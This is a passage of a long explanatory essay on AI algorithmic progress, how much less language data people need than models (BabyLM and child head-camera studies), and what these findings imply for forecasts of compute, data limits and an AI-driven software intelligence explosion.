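The largest uncertainty is scale, since 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP is about a millionth of the compute used to train a leading model in 2024. Patel and Han warn that clean data may matter more for small models, which have little capacity to waste on poor text. A large model can learn from almost any useful text. Its developers also need so much text that, after strict filtering, they would have to repeat what was left dozens of times. This usually gives worse results than training on a larger collection of lower average quality.

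But the budget was also too small to show the benefit of the newer collections' larger size. Under the Chinchilla law, 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP is best spent on training a model with about 300 million parameters on about 6 billion tokens. OpenWebText, the 2019 collection, has more tokens than that, so the experiment mainly tested the quality of the text. A budget a thousand times larger would require more text than OpenWebText contains, but the newer collections would still be large enough.

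A 2024 comparison by Jeffrey Li and colleagues, which Gundlach and colleagues cite, covers budgets 10 to 1,000 times larger. Most older web collections were within a factor of three of one another in efficiency, while the team's own filtered collection improved efficiency by a factor of ten. The benefit of better text therefore persists at those budgets, although leading models use far larger ones.

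The experiment probably undervalues methods too. Patel and Han argue that much research on model design aimed to make large training runs possible, for example by preventing them from becoming unstable or running out of memory. Such a change may be essential at 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP even if it saves no compute at 10<sup>19</sup>.

### Gains that grow with scale

Epoch AI's best-known estimate is that the compute needed for a given performance falls by a factor of about three each year. Ho and colleagues derived it by fitting an extended version of the Chinchilla law to results from about 230 language models published between 2012 and 2023. They found that the compute needed halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% range of 4.5 to 14.3 months. According to Ho's newsletter, a recalculation with newer data gives the same central figure but a wider range, from a factor of 1.5 to a factor of 64 a year.

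Their estimate amounts to a roughly 22,000-fold gain over about a decade. Physical compute contributed more, growing about a millionfold in the same period. Between a simple 2012 network and GPT-3, the study attributed 49% of the improvement to larger models, 32% to more text, 17% to more efficient use of text and 2% to more efficient use of parameters. The 17% includes any improvement in the quality of the text. Ho later warned that small changes to the fitting procedure can make parameter efficiency look more important than data efficiency.

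Gundlach and colleagues tried to find the inventions behind the factor of 22,000. They replaced parts of a small modern transformer with older versions, one at a time. Most of the newer parts saved less than half the compute. Multiplied together, the separate savings from four of them came to a factor of 3.55, but when they replaced all four at once, the difference was a factor of only 1.33. They compare this to putting the engine of a Model T into a modern car, where it might run worse than in the original. Testing parts one at a time can therefore exaggerate what each contributed.

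The large gains came from changes that become more valuable as budgets grow. In the team's experiments, the avoidable part of the loss fell as *C*<sup>−0.093</sup> for the transformer and as *C*<sup>−0.067</sup> for the older LSTM. Setting the two losses equal gives the transformer's compute-equivalent gain on a budget of *C*:

$$\text{gain} \propto C^{\,0.093/0.067 - 1} \approx C^{\,0.39}$$

Each tenfold increase in the budget thus multiplies the transformer's advantage by about 2.4, even if nobody invents anything new.

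The team's results extrapolate to a 352-fold gain from switching from the LSTM to the transformer at a typical computing budget for a notable model in 2023, about 1.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP. Chinchilla's better balance between model size and amount of training text contributes a factor of 3.7, and everything else the team counted contributes a factor of 2.6. Multiplied together, these give a total gain of about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year.

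The yearly rate of improvement also depends on the baseline model. If transformers of a single design grow in line with past budgets, their efficiency improves by 63% a year relative to LSTMs but does not improve relative to ordinary transformers. Some of what Epoch AI counted as progress in methods may therefore have come from larger budgets.

These figures are long extrapolations from very small models. If the difference between the two exponents were 25% smaller or larger, the total could be anywhere from 485 to 35,860. The team also did not test different training text. The estimate of 22,000 is 6.5 times the team's total, and better data is one of several possible explanations for the difference. Alex Fogelson, a co-author, has stressed that the team does not claim data must account for it.

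### Byrnes's breakdown

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* sorts improvements into five kinds. The first is changes to the core learning method. Byrnes, who admits having no experience training language models, estimates that those made since 2018, apart from the transformer itself and the Chinchilla correction, add up to less than a factor of ten, or about 30% a year. The second kind lets models handle longer texts, and Byrnes doesn't try to quantify it. The third makes programs run faster on particular chips, but these gains are limited because a chip cannot be more than 100% busy. The fourth is better data. The last covers changes such as training models to reason at length, which Byrnes thinks are important but hard to express as efficiency.

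As a check, Byrnes looked at nanochat, a small language model by Andrej Karpathy, who also rebuilt the 1989 digit reader. It matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, and training nanochat cost $73, roughly 600 times less. Byrnes suggests this split:

| Source of the saving | Factor |
|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6 |
| Better learning methods | 5 |
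| Programs better adapted to the chips | 2.5 |
| Better data | 8 |

Byrnes chose these factors to multiply to 600, so they are plausible guesses rather than measurements. But seven months later, Patel and Han's experiment also started from GPT-2 and text like its training data. They found factors of 12 for data and 3.7 for recipes, close to Byrnes's 8 and 5.

Byrnes also disputes a much higher estimate by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who guessed in 2025 that better methods were worth about a factor of four a year. Over seven years, that rate would give a total factor of about 16,000. Byrnes suspects double counting. For example, when a company buys more chips, communication delays between them might lower the share of their capacity in use from 60% to 40%. If its engineers then restore it to 60%, the company might count this as a 1.5-fold gain from better methods, although an outsider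 would already have counted the new chips at 60%. A reader objected that Amodei had given only the current rate, and that progress may have been slower before. Byrnes doubts that it was much slower, because the easiest improvements should have come first.

### Differences in definition and in fact

Much of the spread between the estimates comes from differences in what they count.

| Estimate | Period | What it counts | Gain per year |
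|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 2012–2023 | Methods and data, as budgets grow | About 3 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2012–2023 | Methods, as budgets grow | 2.1 |
| Patel and Han | 2019–2025 | Methods and data, at a fixed small budget | 1.57 |
| Byrnes | 2018–2026 | Core methods after the transformer | Under 1.3 |

Patel and Han's rate is lower than Epoch AI's partly because their experiment begins after the transformer was introduced and keeps the budget fixed. Starting in 2012 would make methods look far more important because, if the extrapolation to large budgets is right, the switch to the transformer alone contributed more than all the data improvements Patel and Han measured.

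The measured benefit of data also depends on the choice of score. Ho and colleagues measured how well models predict Wikipedia articles and news text. Carefully selected educational pages probably help a model more with answering exam questions than with predicting this kind of text, so a study based on prediction loss is likely to find less benefit from data than one based on tests.

The studies largely agree that, at a fixed computing budget, publicly known improvements to core methods since the first transformers have saved less than a factor of ten in computing power. Patel and Han found a factor of 3.7. Gundlach's team, whose study stopped at 2023, found 2.6, not counting the Chinchilla correction.

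Their disagreement is about the leading companies. Ho's best guess is that efficiency improves about 10 times a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50, once training after the initial text stage is included. Ho finds this rate puzzling because it would make DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released almost six years after GPT-2, nearly a million times more efficient than GPT-2, although the two designs are not that different. Ho thinks that such rates are partly explained by better data and partly by some methods helping more at larger scale, but is not convinced that these two factors account for the whole gain.

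Patel had already argued in June, in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, that data drives most progress, because open models trail the best closed ones by only about four months. Competitors can collect a model's answers and train on them, but they cannot copy its developer's training tricks that way. The short lag is therefore some evidence for Patel's view, but tricks also spread through papers and staff who change jobs.

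Data that OpenAI published in November 2026 shows how little outsiders can infer from results alone. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyses OpenAI's figures for 13 models, all tested on the same held-out material from the company's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

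*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, discusses a chart of models' loss by release date, on which GPT-5.2 scored little better than GPT-4, a model almost three years older. Mowshowitz concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from reasoning and other training after the initial training on text. However, GPT-5.2 could have reached its loss with much less compute than GPT-4, which would count as a large compute-equivalent gain. The chart doesn't show whether it did, or whether better text, better methods or bigger budgets made loss fall faster in 2026.

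## Why people learn language from less data than machines do

People learn to speak, read and reason from far less language than developers use to train a chatbot. Nobody has recorded everything one person hears while growing up, but Roger Moore's estimates of listening time give a rough total. His figures of 10,000 hours of speech by the age of ten and 2,000 hours a year for adults come to 26,000 hours by the age of 18. At 120 words a minute, that is 7,200 words an hour. Someone who also reads for an hour a day from the age of eight, at 250 words a minute, takes in another 15,000 words a day. Together that makes

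$$26{,}000 \times 7{,}200 + 3{,}650 \times 15{,}000 \approx 240 \text{ million words}$$

Moore's rate for toddlers would give 23 million words over four years, but other estimates for early childhood are higher. *What exactly is Universal Grammar, and has anyone seen it?* multiplies 3,600 words an hour by eight hours a day to get 42 million words between the ages of one and five. Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs*, put the total at about 50 million by the age of five. This twofold difference is very small compared with the gap between children and machines.

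Alibaba trained Qwen 3, an open model from 2025, on 36 trillion tokens. An English token averages about three quarters of a word, so that is roughly 27 trillion words, or 110,000 times as many as the 18-year-old has taken in. A model trained on 10 trillion tokens would have taken in about 30,000 times as many words as the 18-year-old, and one trained on 200 trillion about 600,000 times as many.

### Patel's argument

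In the June 2026 essay *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Dwarkesh Patel made a similar calculation, assuming that a person encounters 200 million words by adulthood, and said that models train on close to a million times as much. That is true only at the top of the range for models. Patel concluded that people are thousands to millions of times more sample-efficient, meaning they need that much less data to reach a given level of performance.

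The brain's size may explain part of the difference, because larger models learn more from each token. The brain has about 100 trillion synapses, while Patel put the leading models at about 5 trillion parameters. But under the Chinchilla law, even an infinitely large model would need only 7 to 8.5 times less text than a compute-optimal one. Patel therefore argued that people must be on a different scaling curve, which current models could not reach by getting larger.

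According to the corrected law, size alone would not make up for having so little text. A model with 100 trillion parameters that made one pass through 320 million tokens, equivalent to 240 million words, would have a loss of about 3.4, compared with 1.97 for Chinchilla. Nearly all of the difference would come from the shortage of text. The law is unreliable this far from the training runs it was fitted to. Better methods for training on scarce text have cut the amount needed by about a factor of five, but no published method comes near a factor of 100,000.

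The argument is weaker where it assumes that people and models reach the same level. Language models have been better than people at predicting the next token since at least 2022, so a person who has taken in 240 million words predicts text less well than a model trained on trillions. People's advantage is in what they can do after so little text, which prediction loss does not measure.

### Data per skill

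A leading model can write in dozens of languages and answer questions about medicine, tax law and medieval history. No single person can, so models need some of their extra text to cover more languages and subjects. Suppose an expert reads 20 million words on a subject, or about 200 long books, and a model knows 10,000 subjects that well. 10,000 experts, one for each subject, would read 200 billion words in total, which is less than a hundredth of the text Qwen 3 was trained on. On these invented but generous figures, breadth explains much of the gap between people and models, but the model still uses more than 100 times as much text.

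A fairer comparison is to train a model on as much text as a person gets and then test particular skills. BabyLM, a yearly competition that began in 2023, does this. Entrants train a model on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller contest. The organisers' own collection for 2025 included 29 million words of conversation with children, 26 million from children's stories and 20 million from film subtitles.

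The main grammar test, BLiMP, has 67,000 pairs of sentences, each with one grammatical sentence and one ungrammatical one. A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. The table combines results from several of the competitions and from related studies. A model that guessed at random would get 50% on every test except the last, where it would get 37.5%.

| Test | Training words | Score |
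|---|---|---|
| Common grammar (BLiMP), best model | 10 million | 81% |
| Common grammar (BLiMP), best model | 100 million | 86% |
| Rarer grammar (PoSH-Bench), GPT-2 design | 10 million | 65% |
| Basic world knowledge (EWoK), best in the 2026 contest | 100 million | 59.5% |
| Everyday physical actions (GlobalPIQA), leading 2026 entries | 10 million | 36–41% |

Individual people score about 90% on BLiMP, a test of grammar, and a majority vote of several people scores 96%. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that some entries were comparable on this test to a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, which Meta had trained on trillions of tokens. The gap in data for common grammar is therefore far smaller than 100,000-fold, and most of the extra text used to train a large model must serve other purposes.

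Rarer grammar is harder for the small models. To turn "the boy who is smiling is happy" into a question, an English-speaking child moves the second "is" and asks "Is the boy who is smiling happy?" Moving the first "is" would produce "Is the boy who smiling is happy?" Few sentences that children hear show which rule is right. Linguists call this the poverty of the stimulus, and Noam Chomsky took it as evidence that children are born with constraints on what a grammar can be. Bazin and colleagues report that models trained on up to 50 million words do little better than chance at forming questions, and that going from 10 to 50 million words does not help. They conclude that results from the small models neither refute Chomsky's argument nor show that inborn grammar is necessary.

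Wilcox (2025) was more favourable about the first competition, concluding that models can learn robust generalisations about language from a human-sized amount of data, though not in the way a child does. The two assessments are consistent if common constructions are easy to learn from statistics and rare ones are not. Models trained on 100 million words also did much worse than children on a test of judging whether a speaker was following the unwritten rules of conversation, such as staying relevant.

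The comparison favours the models in two ways. They get text with the words already separated and spelled, whereas a baby has to find the words in continuous sound. They can also go through the text repeatedly. The organisers set no limit on this at first but later capped it at ten passes, so a model in the larger contest can process a billion words, counting repeats. People may replay memories, but nobody has shown that this is equivalent to hearing everything ten times.

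### The 2026 competition

Recent progress has been slow. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the model that led the 10-million-word contest on 8 September, with an average of 42.25 over nine measures, including grammar, world knowledge and how well a model's predictions match human reading times. An AI research system called Qiushi Engine designed the model and ran the experiments. The model's previous version scored 42.02, and the eight best entries from other teams scored between 40.67 and 41.80.

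In the 100-million-word contest, the best English score on BLiMP in May was 80.75%, according to *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026). The record is 86%, set by GPT-BERT, the 2024 winner. Teams could then make unlimited passes over the training data, which probably explains part of the difference. *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) describes the model with the best score for world knowledge, 59.54%. Changing how the model relates one word to another helped it on most tests, but it was also larger than the standard model it beat, so its size may explain some of the improvement.

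The winning methods mostly change what a model has to predict. GPT-BERT, for example, learns both to predict the next word and to fill in hidden ones. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) explains that the rules limit the number of training words but not the amount of computation. A team with more computing power could therefore in principle get a better score, but Charpentier and colleagues found no strong relationship between training compute and scores in the two main contests of 2025. At this scale, a better method seems to matter more than more computing power.

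### Do sight and touch count as data?

The low scores for world knowledge suggest what the text leaves out. A child learns what happens to a dropped cup by dropping one. In 2006 Koch and colleagues estimated that a human retina sends about 10 million bits a second to the brain. If the second eye adds a fifth more information, and a child has been awake for about 200 million seconds by the age of 12, the child has received

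$$1.2 \times 10^{7} \times 2 \times 10^{8} = 2.4 \times 10^{15} \text{ bits}$$

from the eyes. At about 4 bits of information per token, 40 trillion tokens of text hold 1.6 × 10<sup>14</sup> bits. On this count the child gets 15 times as much data as the model. Patel, who counts the senses as tens to hundreds of billions of tokens by adulthood, gets the opposite answer. At 100 billion, Qwen 3 would still have received 360 times as much. Neither conversion is reliable, because most of what the eyes send is repetitive and nobody knows how much of it helps with language.

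Patel's better reply is that blind people lose most of this stream and are just as intelligent. Deaf people who communicate by signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million words, and they are fully intelligent too. Steven Byrnes has made the same point about people who are both deaf and blind. This is strong evidence that the quantity of sensory data does not explain the gap, but weaker evidence against the idea that a learner needs some experience of objects and people, since a deafblind child still handles things, moves around and interacts with others.

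Researchers have tested the value of sight by training models on video from cameras worn by small children. In 2024 Wai Keen Vong and colleagues used 61 hours from one child and matched each remark with what the camera showed at the time. Given a word such as "ball" and four pictures from the child's surroundings, the model chose correctly 61.6% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. In *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning* (2025), Vong and Lake used about 3.5 times as much video of the same child, with automatic transcripts, and reached 63.2%. CLIP, a model trained on hundreds of millions of captioned images from the web, got 66.7%, so the test leaves little room for improvement. Models trained separately on recordings from each of three children scored 43 to 51% on a harder set of 41 words.

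These models learned some common nouns from about as many hours of video as a child is awake in a week or two, but they went through it many times in shuffled order. According to *Continual Visual and Verbal Learning Through a Child's Egocentric Input* (2026), the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers argues that differences like this from a child's experience undermine any conclusion about how children learn.

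In *EgoBabyVLM*, Lin, Rust and colleagues (2026) ran a larger and stricter test. They trained two kinds of model on 863 hours of video from cameras worn by young children, then tested them on words of all frequencies and on simple grammar by asking which of two options matched. The models scored 50.5% and 53.6%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The same designs scored 61.9% and 66.5% after training on a similar number of captioned photographs.

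Captioned photographs differ from a child's experience largely in how often the words match the picture. A caption describes its photograph, but a parent may say "where's your shoe?" when no shoe is in sight. *Objects Before Words* (2026) notes that the named object may appear a few seconds later, or half hidden in a crowded room. Models improved modestly when they had a built-in tendency to pick out objects first. Lin and colleagues tested the effect of mismatches by shuffling captions among photographs. With a quarter of the captions shuffled, the better model's score fell only from 66.5% to 65.9%. With three quarters shuffled it was 61.2%, and with all of them shuffled it fell to chance.

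Children learn from the kind of data in the recordings, so it must be possible to learn from it better than current methods do. These methods can't yet use it to reduce the amount of text a model needs. Training the language part of each model together with the video did not improve its scores on text-only tests. The scores fell from 72.4% to 71.4% for one design and from 58.8% to 54.6% for the other.

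### Learning from sound and conversation

A few models learn from day-long recordings made around infants, which include crying, background noise and people talking over one another. One model learned from 4,300 hours recorded in the homes of American children under five. *BabyHuBERT* (2025) describes a successor for several languages, which was trained on 13,000 hours according to *BabAR* (2026). That is longer than all the speech a ten-year-old has heard by Moore's count, though the recordings contain much besides speech.

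Both models learn from sound without transcripts. The earlier one did much better on tasks involving children's speech than models trained on adult speech. *Analysis of Self-Supervised Speech Models on Children's Speech and Infant Vocalizations* (Li, Hasegawa-Johnson and McElwain, 2024) found that models trained on home recordings represent speech sounds in their middle layers and use these representations to tell crying, fussing and babbling apart. This shows that such recordings can teach a machine something about the sounds of speech, but not that it can learn words or grammar from them, because researchers built these models mainly to analyse recordings of children.

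Children can also talk back, but it is unclear how much they need to. *Infants who are rarely spoken to nevertheless understand many words* (Foushee and Srinivasan, 2024) found that Tseltal infants in Mexico knew common nouns, as well as greetings they could only have learned by overhearing. But studies cited in *What exactly is Universal Grammar, and has anyone seen it?* found that hearing children of deaf parents do not learn to speak normally from mere exposure to speech. Perhaps overhearing works when a child can watch what the speakers are doing.

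In 2025, BabyLM tested learning through conversation by letting small models learn from a larger one. The winning model wrote story endings and received marks for coherence, readability and creativity. It averaged 54.4 on the language tests, just above the 54.1 of the organisers' own model, which learned from corrections. The best model in the ordinary 100-million-word contest, which had no teacher, scored 63.0. The designs differed, so these scores are weak evidence of what conversation could add with a better method.

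### What a genome can hold

Another explanation is that evolution did most of the training before birth. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs. Each is one of four kinds, which takes 2 bits to record, so the whole genome holds at most

$$3 \times 10^{9} \times 2 = 6 \times 10^{9} \text{ bits} \approx 0.75 \text{ gigabytes}$$

Patel put the genome at 3 gigabytes, which counts each base pair as a byte. The genome has only one bit for every 17,000 synapses in the brain, and it must also encode the rest of the body. It therefore cannot store the strength of each connection, as a trained model's file does. It cannot contain English either, since a child of any ancestry learns whatever language people speak nearby.

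A genome has room for a learning rule, a general plan for wiring the brain, and drives such as curiosity. The neuroscientist Adam Marblestone has suggested that the drives, which determine what the brain learns to pursue, were the most important thing evolution produced. All three are parts of a learning method. If they explain why people need less data to learn language, then people have a better method because of evolution, and machines still need one.

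Even a simple starting point can help a model learn language. In 2026 Lee and colleagues first trained a model on 160 million tokens of patterns generated by simple random rules, with no language in them. The model then learned from ordinary text 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast as one without this preparation. A short program can generate such patterns, so useful preparation can take up very little space. But the gain is tiny compared with the gap between how much data people and machines need.

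### Does choosing what to learn make examples worth more?

Learners who can choose their own examples may need far less data. Someone trying to find a number between 1 and 1,000 needs at most ten yes-or-no questions if each one halves the remaining range. If someone else picked limits at random and said whether the number was above each one, the guesser would need about 1,500 answers on average to be certain. People ask questions, reread difficult passages and look towards whatever puzzles them, while a model in ordinary training doesn't choose the text it learns from.

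Experiments have found much smaller gains. Many BabyLM teams ordered their text from easy to hard, which did not reliably help. Using the model's errors to guide training works better. The 2025 winner in the 10-million-word contest hid the words its model was worst at predicting, and averaged 58.3 on the language tests, one point above the best of the organisers' models.

The head-camera results also suggest that choosing what to look at is not enough to explain why children need less data. A child decides where to turn the camera, so the recordings already reflect the child's choices, but models learn little from these recordings. However, those choices suit what the child does not yet know, and may be less useful to a model with different gaps.

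### Is the gap mostly an unfair comparison?

Some AI researchers argue that these factors together account for most of the gap. In their view, people come to any new task with years of experience, while a model begins with random parameters. A 2018 experiment by Dubey and colleagues illustrates this. Players finished a simple video game in under two minutes, but players needed more than 20 minutes when the experimenters disguised objects such as ladders and monsters. Trained language models also learn quickly in some settings. They can often use an unfamiliar notation after one example in a prompt.

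Patel replied that even trained models need far more practice than an educated person to master a new skill. A programmer doesn't need a hundred professors to learn another programming language. Models also need a lot of data before they can learn from examples in a prompt. Charpentier and colleagues cite a finding that the mechanism for this appears only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, or 8 to 16 times what a person encounters by adulthood.

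Those who think it unfair to compare people's data needs with machines' expect known techniques to close much of the remaining gap. In one technique, a program learns a model of how the world behaves and practises inside it. EfficientZero V2, a 2024 program, did this with simple video games. After two hours of play, it beat the human score in 15 of 26 games, but it did very badly in several that require long exploration.

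Byrnes thinks machines would still lag behind people if they had as much earlier experience. Developers could let a program spend the equivalent of 18 years watching videos and exploring virtual worlds, then give it 30 hours of driving lessons. Byrnes argues that no known program would then drive as well as a teenager, because companies would otherwise have used it instead of collecting billions of miles of driving data. A defender of the opposing view gave a 60% chance that a much larger version of EfficientZero V2 could learn to drive from about two years of varied experience. Nobody has run either experiment. Byrnes's is the better test because it gives the machine as much earlier experience as a teenager has, but a failure could still mean that the program was too small.

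### What the gap says about method

People acquire adult language from about 240 million words and an ordinary childhood, so the small amount of text is not an absolute barrier. A method that learns much more from the same data is possible. BabyLM shows that existing methods are nearly good enough for common grammar but not for rare constructions or everyday knowledge.

*We are in an Algorithmic Overhang*, a post on the forum LessWrong, predicted that a handful of papers could describe the brain's learning algorithm, and that the algorithm would run at scale within ten years of their publication. Asked how likely this was, the author answered "at least 10%". One commenter thought it quite likely that the brain uses a very different algorithm, but put the chance of the ten-year prediction coming true at well under 5%.

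Nor does needing little data mean needing little computing power. At Carlsmith's best guess of 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, a brain performs about 6 × 10<sup>23</sup> in 18 years, or 2.4 × 10<sup>15</sup> for each word its owner hears or reads. The version of GPT-BERT that the BabyLM organisers trained in 2025 had 120 million parameters and processed 1.6 billion tokens, which takes

$$6 \times 1.2 \times 10^{8} \times 1.6 \times 10^{9} \approx 1.2 \times 10^{18} \text{ FLOP}$$

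or 1.2 × 10<sup>10</sup> for each of its 100 million distinct words. By this count the brain does 200,000 times as much work per word. Most of that work has nothing to do with language, and Carlsmith's estimate could be wrong by a factor of 100 either way. Still, people may get more out of each word partly because they spend more computation on it. Today's small models would gain little from the same treatment, since extra compute has done so little for BabyLM scores. They would first need a method that could put it to use.

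## What each answer implies for forecasts of AI progress

If computing power sets the pace of AI, a forecast needs two numbers: how much power is enough, and how fast power grows. Moravec made such a forecast in 1998. He put the human brain at 100 million MIPS, thought human-like machines would make economic sense once their "brains" cost about $1,000, and predicted that home computers would have that much power before 2030. For a research machine with 500 MIPS in 1998, a doubling time of *d* years and a threshold of *T* MIPS, the date is

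$$1998 + d\,\log_2\!\left(\frac{T}{500}\right)$$

| Power doubles every | 100 million MIPS | Ten times as much |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 2016 | 2019 |
| 18 months | 2024 | 2029 |
| 24 months | 2033 | 2040 |

A tenfold error in the threshold for computing power moves the forecast date by only three to seven years. But Carlsmith's estimates of the brain's computing power span a factor of 10,000, which moves the date by about 18 years if available power doubles every 16 months, roughly the pace from 1998 to 2017.

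### How fast computing capacity is growing

Epoch AI's *Data Insights* and related pages give these recent growth rates:

| Measure | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter, 2023 | About 6 times |
| The same, since 2024 | 2.5 times |
| Largest single data centre, since August 2024 | 3.3 times |
| Total computing capacity, latest year | 2.6 times |
| Capacity to run AI agents, latest year | 4.6 times |

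Epoch AI sees some sign that chip sales have slowed further since 2024, but the change is not statistically significant and could be a lull between generations of chips.

Much of the growth comes from higher spending. In 2025 Epoch AI found that the performance of leading AI supercomputers doubled every nine months, while their cost doubled every 13 months. Performance per dollar therefore doubled only every 29 months, and spending accounted for about 70% of the growth. If spending levelled off and performance per dollar kept improving at the same rate, a tenfold increase in performance would take eight years, compared with two and a half years at 2.5-fold annual growth.

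Spending cannot keep rising this fast indefinitely. In June 2026 Epoch AI reported that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis expects the supply of chip-making machines from the Dutch company ASML to be the main limit by 2030.

### Was Moravec right?

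Moravec correctly predicted the price of computing power. In January 2025 Nvidia launched the RTX 5090 gaming card at a list price of $1,999, or about $1,000 in 1998 money. It performs about 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP per second, which is 100 million MIPS if one operation counts as one instruction.

Rented computing power costs a similar amount. Dwarkesh Patel, in *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, put the rent for a gigawatt of AI computing at $10 billion to $13 billion a year. According to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026), the world's AI chips matched 15 million of Nvidia's H100s and drew over 10 gigawatts. Together, these figures imply a rent of roughly $7,000 to $9,000 a year for an H100, which performs about 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second. The computing power Moravec estimated for a brain is a tenth of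 that, and would rent for roughly $700 to $900 a year.

A stricter count of instructions puts a desktop processor with 16 cores, 5 billion cycles a second and four instructions per cycle at only 320,000 MIPS, about a three-hundredth of the target. But Moravec counted specialised hardware, crediting Deep Blue with 3 million MIPS at chess although its general-purpose power was only about 1,000 MIPS.

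Memory is much further behind. Moravec thought the brain held the equivalent of 100 million megabytes, but the gaming card has 32,000. A model with 5 trillion parameters, which is Dwarkesh Patel's guess for the leading models, would fill more than 150 such cards at one byte per parameter.

AI did not reach human-level ability when the hardware became cheap. Moravec had expected it to come in stages. He compared advancing computers to a flood that had reached the foothills of chess and theorem proving, and expected it to take another half century to cover peaks such as hand-eye coordination. Progress has followed that order so far. AI now solves famous mathematical problems, but Patel pointed out on the Dwarkesh Podcast in June 2026 that millions of hours of demonstrations had not taught robots to do complex, open-ended tasks. A person can learn to operate a robot arm remotely within hours.

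Training also took far more than the thousandfold extra computing power that Moravec had allowed for. According to Epoch AI, the largest AI data centre had the computing power of 300,000 H100s by June 2025. That is three million times Moravec's figure for the brain.

Even a good forecast of computing power is not enough to predict when particular abilities will appear. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reports that GPT-3.5 could converse fluently at a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 could reason step by step at 0.91. Powerful abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics emerged below 0.8. OpenAI says nobody could predict that these abilities would appear at those levels.

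### Forecasts based on data or method

If data is the limit, a forecaster compares the amount of text available with the amount used to train a model. Qwen 3 trained on 36 trillion tokens in 2025, and the stock of public text is estimated at 300 trillion. If the amount used doubles every year, it will equal the whole stock in about three years. It would take one and a half years with the low estimate of the stock and nearly five with the high one.

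It is harder to forecast how much new data developers can make. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* explains that AI can make useful training data for tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics or coding. Most work can't be checked this way. Andrew Ho, a former OpenAI researcher, expects AI companies to need more than $100 billion of targeted data collection, according to The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI researcher bets $100 billion will flow into training data*. Ho has a financial interest in this forecast because his new business sells such data, but he gives the concrete example of complex bioinformatics analyses, where even GPT-5.6 Sol succeeds only about 30% of the time. On this view, AI will acquire different skills at different times, starting with those that are easy to check.

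If method is the limit, forecasters can give only probabilities. Suppose researchers have a 10% chance each year of finding the missing method. The median wait is then 6.6 years, with a 10% chance that it takes more than 22. A long stall is weak evidence of when the next advance will come. For example, Fortner declared speech recognition dead a year before neural networks cut errors on telephone speech by a third.

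Progress after a discovery can be sudden if computing power has already built up. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) reports that before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, factories were making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games, and vast amounts of text were already in digital form. AI computing capacity has grown about a thousandfold since the beginning of 2022.

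Less hardware is idle today because companies use their chips to serve customers, but they could still move many of those chips to a new method quickly. If chip sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, a method discovered in five years will have about 100 times as much new capacity available each year as one discovered now.

### Would a shortage of data stop AI from improving itself?

AI itself might develop a better method. In *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), the research organisation Forethought argues that data shortages would slow but not stop a "software intelligence explosion", in which AI improves AI software at an accelerating pace while computing power stays roughly constant.

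The explosion would start roughly when a company's AI systems could make as much research progress alone as its human researchers could without AI. Forethought guesses that the two together would supply ten times as much research effort. If progress grows as the square root of effort, software would improve about three times as fast (10<sup>0.5</sup>). Hanson had asked Moravec for this kind of production function, but the exponent is still a guess.

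Training AI to do the research may take a lot of data. There is plenty of code to learn from, but little data that demonstrates good research judgement. Companies might have to record researchers' screens or build practice tasks for most parts of the job. Forethought says this could cause a significant delay but gives no figure, so its more confident claims apply only once AI can do the research.

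AI has so far relied on rapidly growing training sets. Forethought doesn't expect the need for more data to delay progress significantly, because better software gets the same ability from less data and compute, and researchers can reuse the same data in every experiment. The weakest premise of this argument is that software would have improved as fast without growing budgets. Gundlach and colleagues found that most of the gain they measured came from changes that help more at larger scale.

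Forethought accepts that this could block the explosion but classifies it as a shortage of compute. Models of the explosion use *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles with each doubling of total research effort. Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1. If *r* appears to be 1.5 but half of past progress depended on growing compute, the true value is 0.75 and progress slows.

Developers now get their best training data from people. OpenAI reportedly paid over 100 former investment bankers about $150 an hour to build financial models to train its AI. Once AI is better than the experts, it will have to produce better data itself, by thinking for longer or by attempting tasks whose answers are easier to check than to find.

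In Forethought's example of the delay, the step from human-level to somewhat superhuman AI takes six months instead of four, and the next step, to superintelligence, takes six weeks instead of a month. Progress still accelerates because both steps are delayed by the same proportion. That assumption is the weak part of the argument, although with these numbers the second step would have to take six times as long as expected to cancel the acceleration. If the steps would otherwise take four and three months, making the first 50% longer and doubling the second would be enough, because both would then take six months.

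AI learned about the transformer from millions of posts, tutorials and programs. If AI invented a new method, no such material would exist, so AI might be worse at using it. Forethought calls this the "paradigm tax". AI could write the missing material, but Forethought admits that AI often learns less from machine-written text than from human writing.

A reader raised the more basic objection that judging which ideas are promising in a changing field may require learning from few examples. If so, the explosion cannot start until AI learns about as efficiently as people, even though the explosion is supposed to discover the method for learning that way. Forethought expects people to keep doing such work at first, and thinks AI alone could get by with constant testing and long reasoning.

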